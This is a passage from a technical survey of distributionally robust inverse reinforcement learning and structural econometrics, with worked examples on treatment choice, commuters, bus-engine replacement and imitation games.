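At b = 0.5, the value is 0.5 for every q. A higher b lowers the value at q = 0.6, and a lower b lowers it at q = 0. The best worst-case value is therefore 0.5, and the policy that achieves it tosses a fair coin for each patient.

Regret is the shortfall from the best policy that also can't see blood pressure, which earns the larger of q and 1 − q. The regret is 1 − b at q = 0 and 0.2b at q = 0.6, and for q in between it never exceeds the larger of these two values. The worst-case regret is smallest where the two are equal, at b = 1/1.2 = 0.833, which gives a regret of 0.167.

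| Policy | Value at q = 0.25 | Value at q = 0.6 | Worst-case value | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| B with probability 0.833 | 0.667 | 0.433 | 0.433 | 0.167 |
| B with probability 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The value that a robust policy gives up at the reference distribution is called the price of robustness. The coin toss gives up 0.25 per patient at a share of 0.25 and gains 0.10 at a share of 0.6. The regret policy gives up 0.083 and gains 0.033 at the same shares. In both cases the loss is two and a half times the gain. Both policies beat "always B" only if more than half of the patients have low pressure.

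Each policy's value is linear in q, so someone willing to assign probabilities to the possible shares needs only the average share to compare policies. If that average is below 0.5, "always B" has the highest expected value and any randomisation lowers it. A robust policy is therefore justified only if no such probabilities are available or if a bad result at the new hospital should count for more than its probability.

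Researchers have defended the worst-case criterion on both psychological and logical grounds. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann cite the Ellsberg paradox, in which many people prefer a bet with known odds to one with unknown odds that may be just as good or better. The fact that many people have this preference doesn't show that a hospital should act on it.

The logical defence of the worst-case criterion is a theorem, reported by Kuhn and colleagues, that derives it from three rules for ranking decisions, under a mild technical condition. One rule ranks decision X at least as high as decision Y if every loss distribution that X might produce is one that Y might also produce. The coin toss gives the wrong treatment to 50% of patients whatever the share, and "always B" gives it to between 0% and 60%. Since 50% lies in that range, the rule by itself ranks the coin toss at least as high as "always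 B". Someone who prefers "always B" because the share is probably near 0.25 has to reject this rule, since it does not depend on where in the set the true share is likely to be.

A small error in the set's radius also matters much less under the regret criterion than under the worst-case-value criterion. If the share can't exceed 0.5, both criteria recommend "always B". If it can reach 0.51, the worst-case-value policy switches to the coin toss, which raises the worst-case value from 0.49 to 0.50 but lowers the value at the reference share from 0.75 to 0.50. The regret policy gives B with probability 1/(2u), where u is the highest possible share, so at 0.51 it still gives B to 98% of patients.

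Regret has another advantage when the set contains rewards inferred by IRL. Adding a constant to one reward in the set leaves its fit to the data unchanged but can change which policy has the best worst-case value. Suppose one candidate reward gives 1 for A and 0 for B, and another gives 5 for A and 6 for B. "Always A" has a worst-case value of 1 and "always B" has 0, so A looks safer. Subtracting 10 from both numbers in the second reward changes the worst-case values to −5 and −4, so B looks safer. The constant cancels when regret is computed, which is why several methods for acting on learned rewards use regret.

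Regret depends on the comparison policy, though. If the analyst compared the treatment policy with the doctors, who can see the pressure and always earn 1, the regret would be 1 minus the policy's value. Minimising the worst-case regret would then select the coin toss again.

Both robust policies give B with the same probability to patients with low and high blood pressure, so neither matches the treatment to the patient. At a share of 0.25, no policy can earn more than 0.75 without measuring blood pressure. A policy that measured it and followed the doctors' rule would earn 1 at any share.

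### Robustness to changed dynamics

Much of the work on robust IRL concerns the transition rule instead of the reward. Viano, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, consider a learner who receives demonstrations from an expert in a slightly different environment, such as a car with different brakes. They compare this learner with one whose expert acted in the learner's own environment, and prove that the difference in true value is at most

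γR_max/(1 − γ)² × d

R_max is the largest absolute reward. The distance d is the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of next-state probabilities, taken at the state and action where that sum is largest. With γ = 0.9 and rewards of at most 1, moving one percentage point of probability from one next state to another gives a bound of 1.8, compared with a highest possible return of 10.

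Their robust method changes the fitting loop for maximum causal entropy. During training, an imagined opponent takes control with probability 1 − α at each step and makes the worst available move. Each pass of the loop therefore solves a two-player game instead of an ordinary decision problem. The loop adjusts the reward until the learner and the opponent together visit each state as often as the expert did. After training, the learner acts without the opponent. The reward depends only on the state, because an action that suited the expert's car may not suit the learner's.

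The opponent's strength, 1 − α, serves as the radius of the ambiguity set. In a three-state example, Viano and colleagues show that setting it to d/2 removes the loss, while the standard method has a loss of γd/(1 − γ). Their general bound, however, is looser for the robust method than for the standard one, because it adds a term for the opponent.

In simulated grids, the robust method did better than the standard one when the environments differed a lot and sometimes slightly worse when they were similar. The main comparisons use the best-performing value of α, which someone who can't test the policy under the true reward would not know. Viano and colleagues found that performance fell steadily as the mismatch grew if the opponent was too weak, but suffered only slightly if it was too strong. They suggest half the estimated distance between the environments as a starting point for the opponent's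 strength.

*A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) obtains a similar kind of robustness without stating an ambiguity set. The method estimates the expert's reward and the expert's beliefs about the dynamics at the same time. A prior expresses how accurate those beliefs are likely to be, based on how well they predict the recorded transitions.

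If the prior makes accuracy very likely, the estimated dynamics must fit the recorded transitions but remain free elsewhere. The likelihood then increases as the value of the learner's policy falls, so fitting pushes the dynamics outside the data towards whatever is worst for the learner. In effect, the ambiguity set contains every transition rule that explains the records well. A weak prior can make it hard to distinguish a high reward from an expert's overoptimism about what an action will do.

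Wei and colleagues bound the difference in value between the learner and the expert by two terms, one for policy errors and one for dynamics errors. The dynamics term is proportional to the square root of the KL divergence between the true and estimated transitions and grows with 1/(1 − γ)². In simulated robot tasks, their algorithms outperformed leading offline IRL methods, which add a separate penalty for entering poorly covered states.

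*Balance Equation-based Distributionally Robust Offline Imitation Learning* (Agrawal, Alvi and colleagues, 2026) learns a policy directly from demonstrations in one environment, without a reward. The adversary chooses how often the expert visits each combination of state, action and next state. A balance equation requires the expert to enter each state as often as it leaves, which rules out frequencies the expert could never produce. An earlier method by Panaganti and colleagues lacked this requirement, so it guarded against some impossible cases.

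As with the KL ball, the dual problem turns the adversary into a set of weights. The algorithm gives more weight to recorded transitions where the learner imitates the expert badly, and to those that lead towards such states. It then trains the policy on the weighted data and repeats. Because it only reweights recorded transitions, it can't prepare the policy for transitions missing from the data.

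Agrawal and colleagues tested the method on four simulated robots after changing properties such as gravity, joint stiffness and motor strength. On three of them, it performed better than both plain imitation and the earlier method from Panaganti and colleagues. On the fourth, a running robot called HalfCheetah, it did worse than the earlier method when joint damping or friction increased. Agrawal and colleagues had tuned the radius and learning rate on a different robot, and a preliminary retuning closed most of the gap.

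Their theory is little help in choosing the radius when the horizon is long. If each next-state distribution changes by at most ρ′ in total variation (half the sum of the absolute differences), the visit frequencies change by at most ρ′/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, ρ′ = 0.01 gives a bound of 1, which excludes nothing because total variation cannot exceed 1.

### Distributional IRL

Distributional IRL is different from distributionally robust IRL, despite the similar name. In *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Zhao and Wu (2026) treat the reward for each state and action as random and try to infer its distribution. One of their motivating examples is dopamine, a reward-related signal in the brain that varies from trial to trial even when an animal does the same thing.

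Ordinary IRL compares expected returns, so it can't distinguish two reward distributions with the same mean. Wu and colleagues compare whole distributions of returns using first-order stochastic dominance. The expert's returns dominate the learner's if, for every level z, the expert is at least as likely to get a return above z. The method searches for reward distributions that violate this condition as little as possible while staying close to a prior.

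Bayesian IRL also produces a distribution, but that distribution describes the analyst's uncertainty about a fixed reward. In the treatment example, a distributional account would give "always B" a reward of 1 with probability 0.75 and 0 with probability 0.25. A Bayesian analyst might be unsure whether the probability of a reward of 1 is 0.75 or 0.70, and would assign a probability to each value. A DRO analyst would allow any value from 0.4 to 1 and plan for 0.4.

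In their main experiments, Wu and colleagues train the policy to maximise its average return over the worst 5% of cases. This criterion is a form of CVaR, so it is equivalent to the worst-case expected return over a set of distributions. The set covers reweightings of the returns under the inferred reward, but not errors in the inferred reward itself.

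## Bounding the reward when the distribution of the unobserved part is unknown

Econometricians usually model the unrecorded part of the objective as a random shock, and the reward they estimate depends on the distribution they assume for it. An analyst who doubts that distribution can allow a set of distributions around it, called an ambiguity set, and find the rewards that fit the recorded choices under at least one of them. This gives an interval for each weight or prediction instead of a single number.

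### Where the logit rule comes from

In the econometric account, the demonstrator takes the action that maximizes v(a) + U(a), where v(a) is Q(s,a) from the earlier equations and U(a) is the demonstrator's private shock.

For independent Gumbel (or type-I extreme-value) shocks, Pr(U ≤ u) = exp(−e^(−u)), and the choice probabilities follow in three steps.

1. Fix the shock of action a at u. Action a wins if U(b) is below u + v(a) − v(b) for every other action b. The probability of this is the product of exp(−e^(−u)·e^(v(b)−v(a))) over those actions.
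2. Multiply by the density of u, which is e^(−u)·exp(−e^(−u)). The result is e^(−u)·exp(−S·e^(−u)), where S is the sum of e^(v(b)−v(a)) over all actions, including a itself.
3. Integrate over u. Substituting t = e^(−u) turns this into the integral of e^(−St) from zero to infinity, which is 1/S.

The probability of choosing a is therefore

π(a) = 1/S = exp v(a) / Σ exp v(b)

This is the logit rule, which is also the policy in the soft Bellman equations. The probability that every total falls below m is exp(−e^(−m)·Σ exp v(b)), so the highest total also has a Gumbel distribution, shifted up by log Σ exp v(b). If each shock has mean zero, the expected highest total is the log-sum-exp V(s), so the value function matches too.

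Maximum-causal-entropy IRL thus makes the same assumption about the unobserved part of the reward as the economists' logit model, even if the analyst thinks of the noise as error. The Boltzmann-rational model differs slightly because its demonstrator acts on Gumbel shocks multiplied by 1/β but plans as if no more would come.

*Counterfactual Sensitivity and Robustness* (Christensen and Connault, 2021) points out that researchers usually choose the distribution for computational convenience, that economic theory offers little guidance, and that in many models the data cannot reveal it. The model also assumes that the shocks are independent of the recorded state. The commuter example violates this assumption, because on days when the first route is faster, comfort counts against it by 1.2 on average.

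### The smallest and largest values that fit the data

Christensen and Connault replace the single distribution with a neighbourhood, in a method that *Econometrica* published in 2023. It has three parts.

1. Choose a reference distribution F∗, such as the Gumbel, and a radius δ. The neighbourhood contains every distribution F whose divergence from F∗ is at most δ.
2. Pair each candidate reward θ with each F in the neighbourhood, and keep the pairs that predict the recorded choice probabilities exactly. In a sequential problem, the Bellman equations must also hold under F, in both the recorded environment and any new one.
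3. Choose a quantity of interest k, such as a reward weight or the gain from a new policy, and report its smallest and largest values over the remaining pairs.

Take the one-step case where the demonstrator chooses B 75% of the time and the standard estimate of the reward difference is 1.10. If the difference is really θ, Gumbel shocks would make B win with probability σ(θ). To raise or lower this to 75% with the least divergence, one multiplies the probability of every shock that makes B win by one constant, and the probability of every other shock by another. The resulting KL divergence is

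0.75·log(0.75/σ(θ)) + 0.25·log(0.25/(1 − σ(θ)))

This is the smallest radius at which θ fits the data. At δ = 0.01, the reward difference can be anywhere from 0.78 to 1.43. The interval first includes zero at δ = 0.131. Zero was the true difference in the case where A was unavailable on half the occasions and the data did not record it.

In larger problems, convex duality replaces the search over distributions. For a KL neighbourhood, the largest value of k at a given θ is

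min over η > 0 and λ of { η·log E_F∗[exp((k − λ·g)/η)] + ηδ + λ·P }

P lists the recorded choice probabilities. Each entry of g is 1 if the shocks lead to the corresponding choice and 0 otherwise, so the entry's average is the model's predicted probability of that choice. Unlike the earlier KL dual, this one includes λ, which has one entry for each probability the model must match. The Bellman equations enter in the same way, with a target of zero.

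An inner routine solves this convex problem and an outer routine searches over θ. The inner problem has the same number of unknowns at every radius. The outer search is usually not convex, so Christensen and Connault repeat it from several starting points to avoid local optima. They do not require a unique θ for each F, so the interval includes the effect of any potential shaping that the chosen form of the reward allows.

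A plain KL neighbourhood doesn't work for most sequential models with Gumbel shocks. The Bellman equations contain terms that grow with the shocks, and the Gumbel's right tail is too thick for the exponential averages in the dual to be finite. Christensen and Connault use a hybrid divergence that applies the KL penalty where F makes a shock up to e times as probable as F∗ does, and a quadratic penalty beyond that.

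### Bus engines and the value of a subsidy

In one application, Christensen and Connault use John Rust's 1987 model of bus engine replacement. A manager sees a bus's mileage and decides whether to replace the engine or keep maintaining it. The reward has two unknowns, a replacement cost and a parameter for how fast maintenance costs rise with mileage. Christensen and Connault ask how much average welfare would rise if maintenance costs fell by 10%. They keep each shock's mean and variance the same as under the Gumbel distribution.

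With Gumbel shocks, the gain is about 73. At δ = 0.01, it lies between 44.6 and 105.4. At δ = 1, the upper limit is 160.5 and the lower limit is close to zero, and increasing δ further changes these limits little. The table gives the costs at which the gain is smallest and largest.

| Radius | Maintenance parameter | Replacement cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.29 | 10.2 |
| 0.01 | 1.40 to 3.31 | 7.3 to 13.4 |
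| 0.1 | 0.38 to 4.37 | 4.4 to 16.1 |
| 1 | 0.09 to 5.04 | 3.2 to 17.2 |

The gain is about 32 times the maintenance parameter at every radius where both figures are available, so nearly all the uncertainty about the gain from the subsidy comes from uncertainty about the reward. A manager with low maintenance costs gains little from a proportional subsidy. Such a manager would also have little reason to replace an engine, so the model can fit the recorded replacements only if the replacement cost is low too.

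A radius of 0.01 is small by ordinary standards. The distribution of the difference between the two shocks looks almost exactly logistic at both ends of the interval. If one put the Gumbel shocks back but kept the extreme costs, no predicted choice probability would be off by more than 0.014. Christensen and Connault (2019) note in an earlier version of *Counterfactual Sensitivity and Robustness* that moving the mean of a Gumbel shock by a small amount μ gives a divergence of about μ²/2, so a radius of 0.01 corresponds to a shift of 0.14, or a ninth of the shock's standard deviation.

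Norets and Tang (2014), in *Semiparametric Inference in Dynamic Binary Choice Models*, had already studied this model without assuming a particular shock distribution. Their approach covers choices between two actions with a finite number of recorded states. They generated data from the model with extreme-value shocks. With costs linear in mileage, rewards five times as large as the true ones fitted the data equally well. Without linearity, some rewards that fitted differed from the true ones by more than three orders of magnitude.

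But Norets and Tang's predicted choice probabilities for a changed environment stayed within narrow bounds in most mileage states. An analyst who only wants to predict how often the manager will replace engines may therefore need the distributional assumption much less than one who wants to estimate the manager's costs.

The other application in the 2021 paper re-examines estimates by Chiappori, Salanié and Weiss of what American women gained in the marriage market by finishing college instead of leaving with only some college education. Among white women, the estimated gain went from significantly negative for those born in the early 1940s to significantly positive for those born in the late 1960s. Even at δ = 0.01, Christensen and Connault found that the interval for the gain contained zero for every birth year, which left its sign uncertain.

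Most of the width again came from the inferred preferences. With the preferences fixed at their original estimates, even very large neighbourhoods gave intervals only about as wide as those at δ = 0.01 with the preferences free. An additional restriction required the shock distribution to stay the same when the labels of potential spouses' education levels were rotated or reversed. This cut the intervals by about two thirds at small radii and made the rise over time visible again at δ = 0.01.

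### The commuter's speed weight as an interval

For the commuter, varying only the shape of the shock distribution never brings the true speed weight of +1 into the interval, whatever the radius. Let D be the hidden advantage of the first route, including comfort, and suppose D has the same distribution whether or not that route is faster. With a speed weight of w, the commuter takes the first route if D exceeds −w on days when it is faster, and if D exceeds w on days when it is slower. A positive w would make the first condition easier to meet than the second. But the commuter takes the first route on 40.6% of days when it is faster and 59.4% of days when it is slower, so w has to be negative.

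The ambiguity set must therefore let the hidden part depend on the recorded features. In an extension in Christensen and Connault (2023), *Supplement to "Counterfactual Sensitivity and Robustness"*, each recorded situation has its own shock distribution, which may vary within its own neighbourhood. In the commuter's case, the analyst can keep the logistic noise, fix the comfort weight at its true value of 2, and vary only the share p of days on which the faster route is also the more comfortable one. The speed weight then has to satisfy

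p·σ(w + 2) + (1 − p)·σ(w − 2) = 0.406

Suppose a passenger survey correctly suggests that p is 20%, and the analyst uses this as the reference. The third column gives the KL radius at which each share enters the set, and the last column gives the prediction for a refurbished network where both routes are equally comfortable.

| Days on which comfort favours the faster route | Speed weight | Radius needed | Predicted use of the faster route after refurbishment |
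|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.62 | 0.223 | 83% |
| 20% | 1.00 | 0 | 73% |
| 38% | 0 | 0.082 | 50% |
| 50% | −0.86 | 0.223 | 30% |
| 100% | −2.38 | 1.609 | 8% |

All five rows reproduce the recorded 40.6%, so the analyst cannot choose between them by collecting more data from the old network. At a radius of 0.02, the speed weight lies between 0.60 and 1.28, so the analyst can conclude that the commuter prefers fast routes. At 0.1, the interval runs from −0.14 to 1.50 and the sign is unknown, and at 0.223 the interval widens to −0.86 to 1.62.

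The robust interval is much wider than the 95% interval around the maximum-likelihood estimate, which misses the true weight. Because the survey was accurate, the robust interval contains the true weight at every radius. An analyst who assumed that comfort was unrelated to speed would start from p = 50% and a weight of −0.86. The resulting robust interval would include zero once the radius reached 0.031, but it would not include the true weight until the radius reached 0.193.

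If comfort never favours the faster route, the speed weight is the comfort weight minus 0.38, so it has no upper limit unless the analyst caps the comfort weight. Fixing the variance of the shocks in the bus model serves a similar purpose to this cap.

### Hidden factors that persist

The neighbourhoods so far allow many shapes for the shock distribution, but they rule out shocks that persist, such as a driver's lateness. *Robust Structural Estimation under Misspecified Latent-State Dynamics* (Chen, 2025) studies what happens when the analyst allows for persistence but gets its form wrong.

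Persistence in the unobserved part of the reward affects how the demonstrator values the future. Someone considering a new car may buy now or wait, depending on how long they expect the cars now on sale to stay attractive in ways the data do not record. If the analyst misjudges those expectations, the model assigns the wrong value to waiting, and part of that error carries over into the estimated preferences.

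Chen starts from a standard model in which each period's hidden value is a fixed fraction of the previous one plus fresh noise. The ambiguity set contains joint distributions of this period's and next period's hidden values within a KL radius of the standard model. Each joint distribution must leave the long-run distribution of the hidden value unchanged, so only the way the value moves from one period to the next can vary. This makes the inner problem a form of optimal transport, the kind of problem that defines the Wasserstein distance. The Sinkhorn algorithm solves it quickly by rescaling the joint distribution until both periods have the required distribution.

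Chen applies this to new-car sales in three countries, asking how far two results could move from their reference values.

| Market | Price elasticity | Consumer surplus from a further $3,000 electric-car subsidy | Lowest surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 15.24% | 102.75% | $309 million |
| United Kingdom | Not above Germany's | 25.17% | $2,584 million |
| France | 6.20% | 24.73% | $1,243 million |

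The price elasticity, which measures how demand responds to a small price change, moved much less than the value of the subsidy did. The German surplus stayed positive even in the worst case, so the deviation of more than 100% must have been upward. Buyers would benefit in all three countries under every distribution in the set, but the German figure is too uncertain for a careful comparison of benefits and costs.

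Elasticities were less stable in Chen's second application, to New York taxi drivers. The response of working time to earnings could change by up to 76.83% for weekday drivers and 42.84% for weekend drivers.

### Why predictions are more fragile than fit

To predict choices under new conditions, the analyst uses the assumed shock distribution twice, first to infer the reward from the recorded choices and then to work out what someone with that reward would do in the new environment. An error in the first step tends to cancel in the second if the environment stays the same, but it may not if the environment changes, as with the commuter's fitted speed weight after the refurbishment.

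The records also reveal only a small part of the shock distribution. Suppose an agent makes a one-step choice between two actions, with a known reward and shocks independent of the recorded state. The choice frequency in each recorded state shows how often the shocks outweigh the difference in reward between the actions there. If a policy moves that difference to a level between those of two recorded states, the new choice probability must lie between their two frequencies, whatever the distribution. If it moves the difference outside the recorded range, the prediction depends on a tail of the distribution that the data don't cover. Christensen and Connault give this as a reason predicted choice probabilities can be especially sensitive. It may also help explain why Norets and Tang found narrow limits for most mileage states but not all.

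The 2019 paper uses the example of two firms deciding whether to enter a market. Before a new tax, exactly one firm enters 75% of the time. With normally distributed shocks, the model predicts that the tax will reduce this to 14.3%. At a KL radius of 0.2, other distributions that fit the pre-tax data equally well give predictions from zero to about 32%, and with no limit on the radius the highest possible prediction is 37.9%. The model therefore predicts a fall under all of these distributions, but the size of the fall depends on which one is assumed.

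New observations help most if they come from conditions the old records did not cover. For the commuter, 100 days on a network with equally comfortable routes would probably settle the sign of the speed weight. The expected share of days on the faster route is 73%, with a standard error of about four percentage points, and any share above 50% implies a positive estimate.

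## Fitting against the worst demonstrator consistent with the data

The interval for the commuter's speed weight gives the analyst a range of rewards. If the analyst needs a single reward or policy, they can choose the one that performs best against the worst demonstrator consistent with the data. This protection depends on how the method measures performance and which demonstrators it allows.

### A robust version of the likelihood

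The most direct robust version of maximum likelihood minimises the highest average of −log π(a|s) that any distribution Q in a KL ball around the record can produce:

min over w of max over Q of E_Q[−log π(a|s)]

Putting this loss into the dual formula for a KL ball gives each recorded action a weight proportional to

π(a|s)^(−1/λ)

where λ is the adversary's penalty for each unit of divergence. At λ = 1, the weight is one divided by the probability that the model gives the action, so an action with a probability of 0.1 counts nine times as much as one with a probability of 0.9. At λ = 2 the ratio is 3, and at λ = 0.5 it is 81. A larger radius means a lower λ.

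The weights depend on the policy and the policy depends on w, so the fitting loop has to update both in turn. The gradient is also no longer the difference in feature counts, because that formula holds only if every step of a trajectory keeps its usual weight.

In the one-choice case, where the demonstrator chooses B 75% of the time, the robust estimate of the reward difference is the ordinary estimate multiplied by λ/(1 + λ). At λ = 1 (a radius of 0.033), the estimate falls from 1.10 to 0.55. It reaches zero at a radius of 0.144 and stays there for larger radii. The adversary always raises the share of the option to which the model assigns lower probability, so fitting the most random behaviour in the ball minimises the worst-case loss.

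Capping the weights has a similar effect. If no record may count more than twice its usual weight, the robust fit minimises the average loss over the worst-fitting half of the data, which is a form of conditional value at risk (CVaR). In the one-choice case, this cap is enough to make the estimate zero.

The reweighting is useful when an ordinary fit predicts poorly in rare situations. Suppose a courier takes the shorter of two roads on 90% of dry days but only 30% of icy days. One day in ten is icy, and the record omits the weather. The ordinary fit assigns the shorter road a probability of 84% every day, and the robust fit at λ = 1 assigns it 70%. The average loss on icy days falls from 1.34 to 0.94, while the loss on dry days rises from 0.34 to 0.45. Since dry days are much more common, the average over all days rises from 0.44 to 0.49. The robust fit is less confident about every day,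 but it still doesn't predict that the courier will usually avoid the shorter road on icy days.

For the commuter, the robust fit moves the speed weight from −0.38 towards zero, which it reaches at a radius of 0.018. No radius makes the weight positive. A planner with a speed weight of zero would choose between the routes with equal probability. This halves its loss on the refurbished network, but on the old network it loses 0.1 a day compared with always taking the slower route.

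A Wasserstein ball has the same limitation. If the adversary can change the recorded difference in speed but not the recorded choice, each unit of change raises the loss by at most |w|. The worst-case loss is therefore the ordinary average loss plus ρ|w|, where ρ is the radius. The added term is a standard penalty on large weights. It reduces the commuter's speed weight to zero at a radius of 0.094, and increasing the radius further does not reverse the weight's sign.

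### Corrupted demonstrations

The robust likelihood doesn't distinguish a rare situation from a recording error, because both produce actions that are unlikely under the model. Suppose a demonstrator chooses B 95% of the time, so the true difference in reward is 2.94, but a logging fault swaps A and B in 5% of the records. The recorded share of B is then 90.5%, and the ordinary estimate is 2.25. At λ = 1, the robust fit gives each record of A about three times the weight of a record of B, although half of the records of A are false. The robust estimate is 1.13, which is further from the true value than the ordinary estimate.

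Classical robust statistics assumes that an adversary has already corrupted part of the data, and the analyst wants to recover the distribution behind the rest. DRO assumes that the data are sound and that the adversary controls the conditions in which the analyst will use the result. Methods for corrupted data therefore give unlikely records less weight, while DRO gives them more.

One method for handling corrupted data is median of means. The analyst splits the demonstrations at random into blocks, averages the loss within each block, and fits the reward to the median of those averages. With 90 demonstrations in nine blocks, four corrupted demonstrations can affect at most four blocks. The median then lies within the range of the unaffected blocks' averages, however extreme the corrupted demonstrations are.

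This works for a few bad demonstrations but not for the faulty log, which affects every block about equally. The median might also ignore valid evidence, such as the courier's icy days if they all fell in a few trajectories. An analyst therefore has to decide whether unlikely records are mistakes or rare situations, which usually requires knowing how the data were collected.

### A game between the learner and the demonstrator

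The adversary in the robust likelihood stays close to the recorded actions. Bashiri, Ziebart and Zhang (2021), in *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning*, allow any demonstrator who has the recorded feature counts, however different the behaviour is otherwise. They define a game in which the learner chooses a policy π, the adversary chooses a demonstrator's policy π′, and L measures how badly π imitates π′:

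min over π of max over π′ of L(π, π′), subject to μ(π′) = μ(D)

This approach uses the demonstrations only for their feature counts and assumes the worst about everything else. The learner can choose any policy, whereas most DRO methods restrict the decision to a particular parametric form.

Suppose a courier chooses among three roads with tolls of 0, 1 and 2, and the only recorded feature is the average toll, which is 1. The adversary's set then includes a courier who always takes the middle road, one who alternates between the cheapest and the most expensive, and one who uses all three equally.

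Bashiri and colleagues prove that if L is the log loss, the learner's best policy is the one that maximum-entropy IRL produces.

1. Let the learner assign a probability P(ζ) to each trajectory ζ, and let the adversary choose the demonstrator's distribution Q(ζ). The learner's loss is the average of −log P(ζ) under Q.
2. If the learner knew Q, its best choice would be P = Q, and its loss would be the entropy of Q. The adversary therefore does best with the highest-entropy distribution that has the required feature counts.
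3. That distribution has the form P(ζ) = exp(w₀ + w·φ(ζ)), where φ(ζ) is the sum of features along the trajectory. This is the maximum-entropy model, with w as the reward weights.
4. If the learner uses this P, its loss is −w₀ − w·μ(D) for every Q in the set, because they all have the same feature counts. The adversary can't raise the loss by choosing a different demonstrator.

In the toll example, the learner gives each road a probability of one third and has a loss of log 3, or about 1.10, whatever the courier does. A learner that gave the middle road a probability of one would match the average toll but have an infinite loss if the courier ever took another road.

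The theorem covers the original 2008 version of maximum-entropy IRL, which measures the entropy of whole trajectories. That version gives the same policy as the soft Bellman equations when transitions are deterministic. When transitions are random, it treats their outcomes as if the demonstrator could partly choose them, an error that the causal-entropy version corrects.

Maximum-entropy IRL is already distributionally robust, because it minimizes the worst-case expected log loss over the set of demonstrators with the recorded feature counts. An alternative has to change the loss or the set, and the robust likelihood changes only the set.

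Changing the loss can change the policy greatly. In the toll example, let L be the squared difference between the tolls of the learner's road and the courier's. The learner does best by always taking the middle road, which limits the loss to 1, whereas choosing each of the three roads equally often allows a loss of 1.67. The adversary's worst demonstrator takes the cheapest road half the time and the most expensive road the other half.

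Bashiri and colleagues note that one can use either player's policy as the result. The learner's policy has the lowest worst-case loss, and the demonstrator's policy has the highest entropy in a generalised sense that depends on L. The two policies are the same with the log loss, but with the other loss in this example they never take the same road. The inferred weight on tolls is zero under both losses, so the choice of loss here affects the imitation but not the inferred reward.

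The game doesn't correct the commuter's speed weight. With the log loss, the learner still infers −0.38, because all the demonstrators the adversary can choose take the faster route equally often on the old network.

### Solving the game

An earlier method by Chen, Monfort and colleagues treats each player's policy as a mixture of deterministic policies that may change over time. With 5 actions, 10 states and 10 time steps, there are 5¹⁰⁰ deterministic policies, or about 10⁷⁰. The method, double oracle, starts with a few policies and repeatedly adds each player's best reply. In the worst case, it still has to add exponentially many policies.

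Bashiri and colleagues use the probabilities of each state and action at each time step instead, which takes only 500 numbers per player in this example. For a policy that doesn't change over time, they use the occupancy measure. If the loss can be calculated by adding up a penalty for each pair of state-action combinations, the game becomes

min over w, max over Q, min over P of PᵀLQ + w·(ΦᵀQ − μ(D))

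P and Q are the occupancy measures of the learner and the demonstrator, L is a table of penalties, and Φ is a table of features. P and Q must both satisfy the balance condition that links each state's visits to the transitions into it. The variable w makes the demonstrator match the recorded feature counts and is also the vector of reward weights. The log loss can't be written in this form, so the method applies only to the alternatives to maximum entropy.

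With a quadratic penalty on w, one can solve for w directly, and the demonstrator has to match the feature counts only approximately. The algorithm then repeats three steps until it converges:

1. For the current Q, find the learner's best P by linear programming.
2. Change Q in the direction that raises the learner's loss and reduces the mismatch in feature counts.
3. Replace Q with the nearest set of visit probabilities that the environment allows.

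Bashiri and colleagues say the method has the advantage of not repeatedly solving an inner reinforcement learning problem, but the linear programme in step 1 amounts to planning with the imitation loss as the cost. They suggest merging this programme with the search for Q, which would avoid a separate planning step.

In simulated grids, the new method took an average of 1.6 seconds over eight repetitions on the smallest problem, of size 128, and 881 seconds on the largest, of size 5,500. Double oracle took 30 and 4,970 seconds on the same problems and found solutions of nearly the same quality. The new method was about 19 to 24 times faster on problems up to size 1,024, but only four to six times faster from size 2,000 upwards.

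In another grid experiment, a loss based on the Euclidean distance between the two agents' positions gave fewer wrong predictions than three more generic losses: a penalty for any mismatch, a penalty for a different action in the same state, and random penalties. This supports using knowledge of the task to choose the loss.

The highway test used a three-lane road on which the agent could change lanes and drive at up to four times the speed of traffic. The features were the agent's lane, its speed and the distances to the nearest cars in each lane, and the true reward was a nonlinear function of them. The demonstrations came from a maximum-entropy policy, so they included mistakes. Bashiri and colleagues calculated the best policy for the weights each method inferred, then measured its value under the true reward in the original environment and in four new ones.

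The method performed well in both settings, while two older methods, maximum margin planning and Abbeel and Ng's projection method, got worse as the number of demonstrations grew. Those methods assume near-optimal demonstrators, and more data make it harder to reconcile the mistakes with that assumption. The experiment did not include maximum-entropy IRL, although it is the natural baseline and its model generated the data. It also used random penalties as the loss. The results therefore show that allowing for noise helps, but not that the new losses improve on the log loss.

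### Inverse optimisation with a Wasserstein ball

Operations researchers study a similar problem called inverse optimisation. An agent receives a signal s, such as a list of prices, and chooses a decision x from a feasible set X(s) to minimise a cost F(s,x). The observer sees the signals and decisions and tries to infer the cost. A sequential problem fits this description if the observer treats the demonstrator's occupancy measure as a single decision, because the expected return is linear in the occupancy measure.

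Mohajerin Esfahani, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Data-driven Inverse Optimization with Imperfect Information*, allow for three kinds of imperfect information:

- Model uncertainty: no candidate cost function has the same preferences as the agent. This is misspecification of the reward class.
- Measurement noise: the recorded signals or decisions differ from the real ones.
- Bounded rationality: the agent accepts any decision whose cost is within δ of the lowest possible.

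Sensor noise and bounded rationality can produce identical records of an agent's decisions. An observer who wants to predict those decisions should exclude the sensor's errors but include the agent's careless mistakes, since they are part of what the agent will do.

Instead of a likelihood, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues use the suboptimality loss, which measures how much worse the observed decision is than the best one under a candidate cost with parameters θ:

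ℓ_θ(s,x) = F_θ(s,x) − min over y in X(s) of F_θ(s,y)

If a route costs 12 under the candidate objective and the best available route costs 9, the loss is 3. For agents with bounded rationality, the observer can subtract δ from the loss and set any negative result to zero. Unlike the Boltzmann model, this approach doesn't need a formula for how often the agent makes each mistake.

The more obvious loss is the squared distance between the observed and predicted decisions. Minimising it is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in general, whereas the suboptimality loss is convex in θ when the cost is linear in θ. If every candidate cost curves upwards in x at a rate of at least c, the squared distance is at most 2/c times the suboptimality loss. The observer has to rule out θ = 0, because an agent with no preferences would find every decision optimal, making the loss always zero.

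The robust problem is

min over θ of max over Q of ρ_Q(ℓ_θ)

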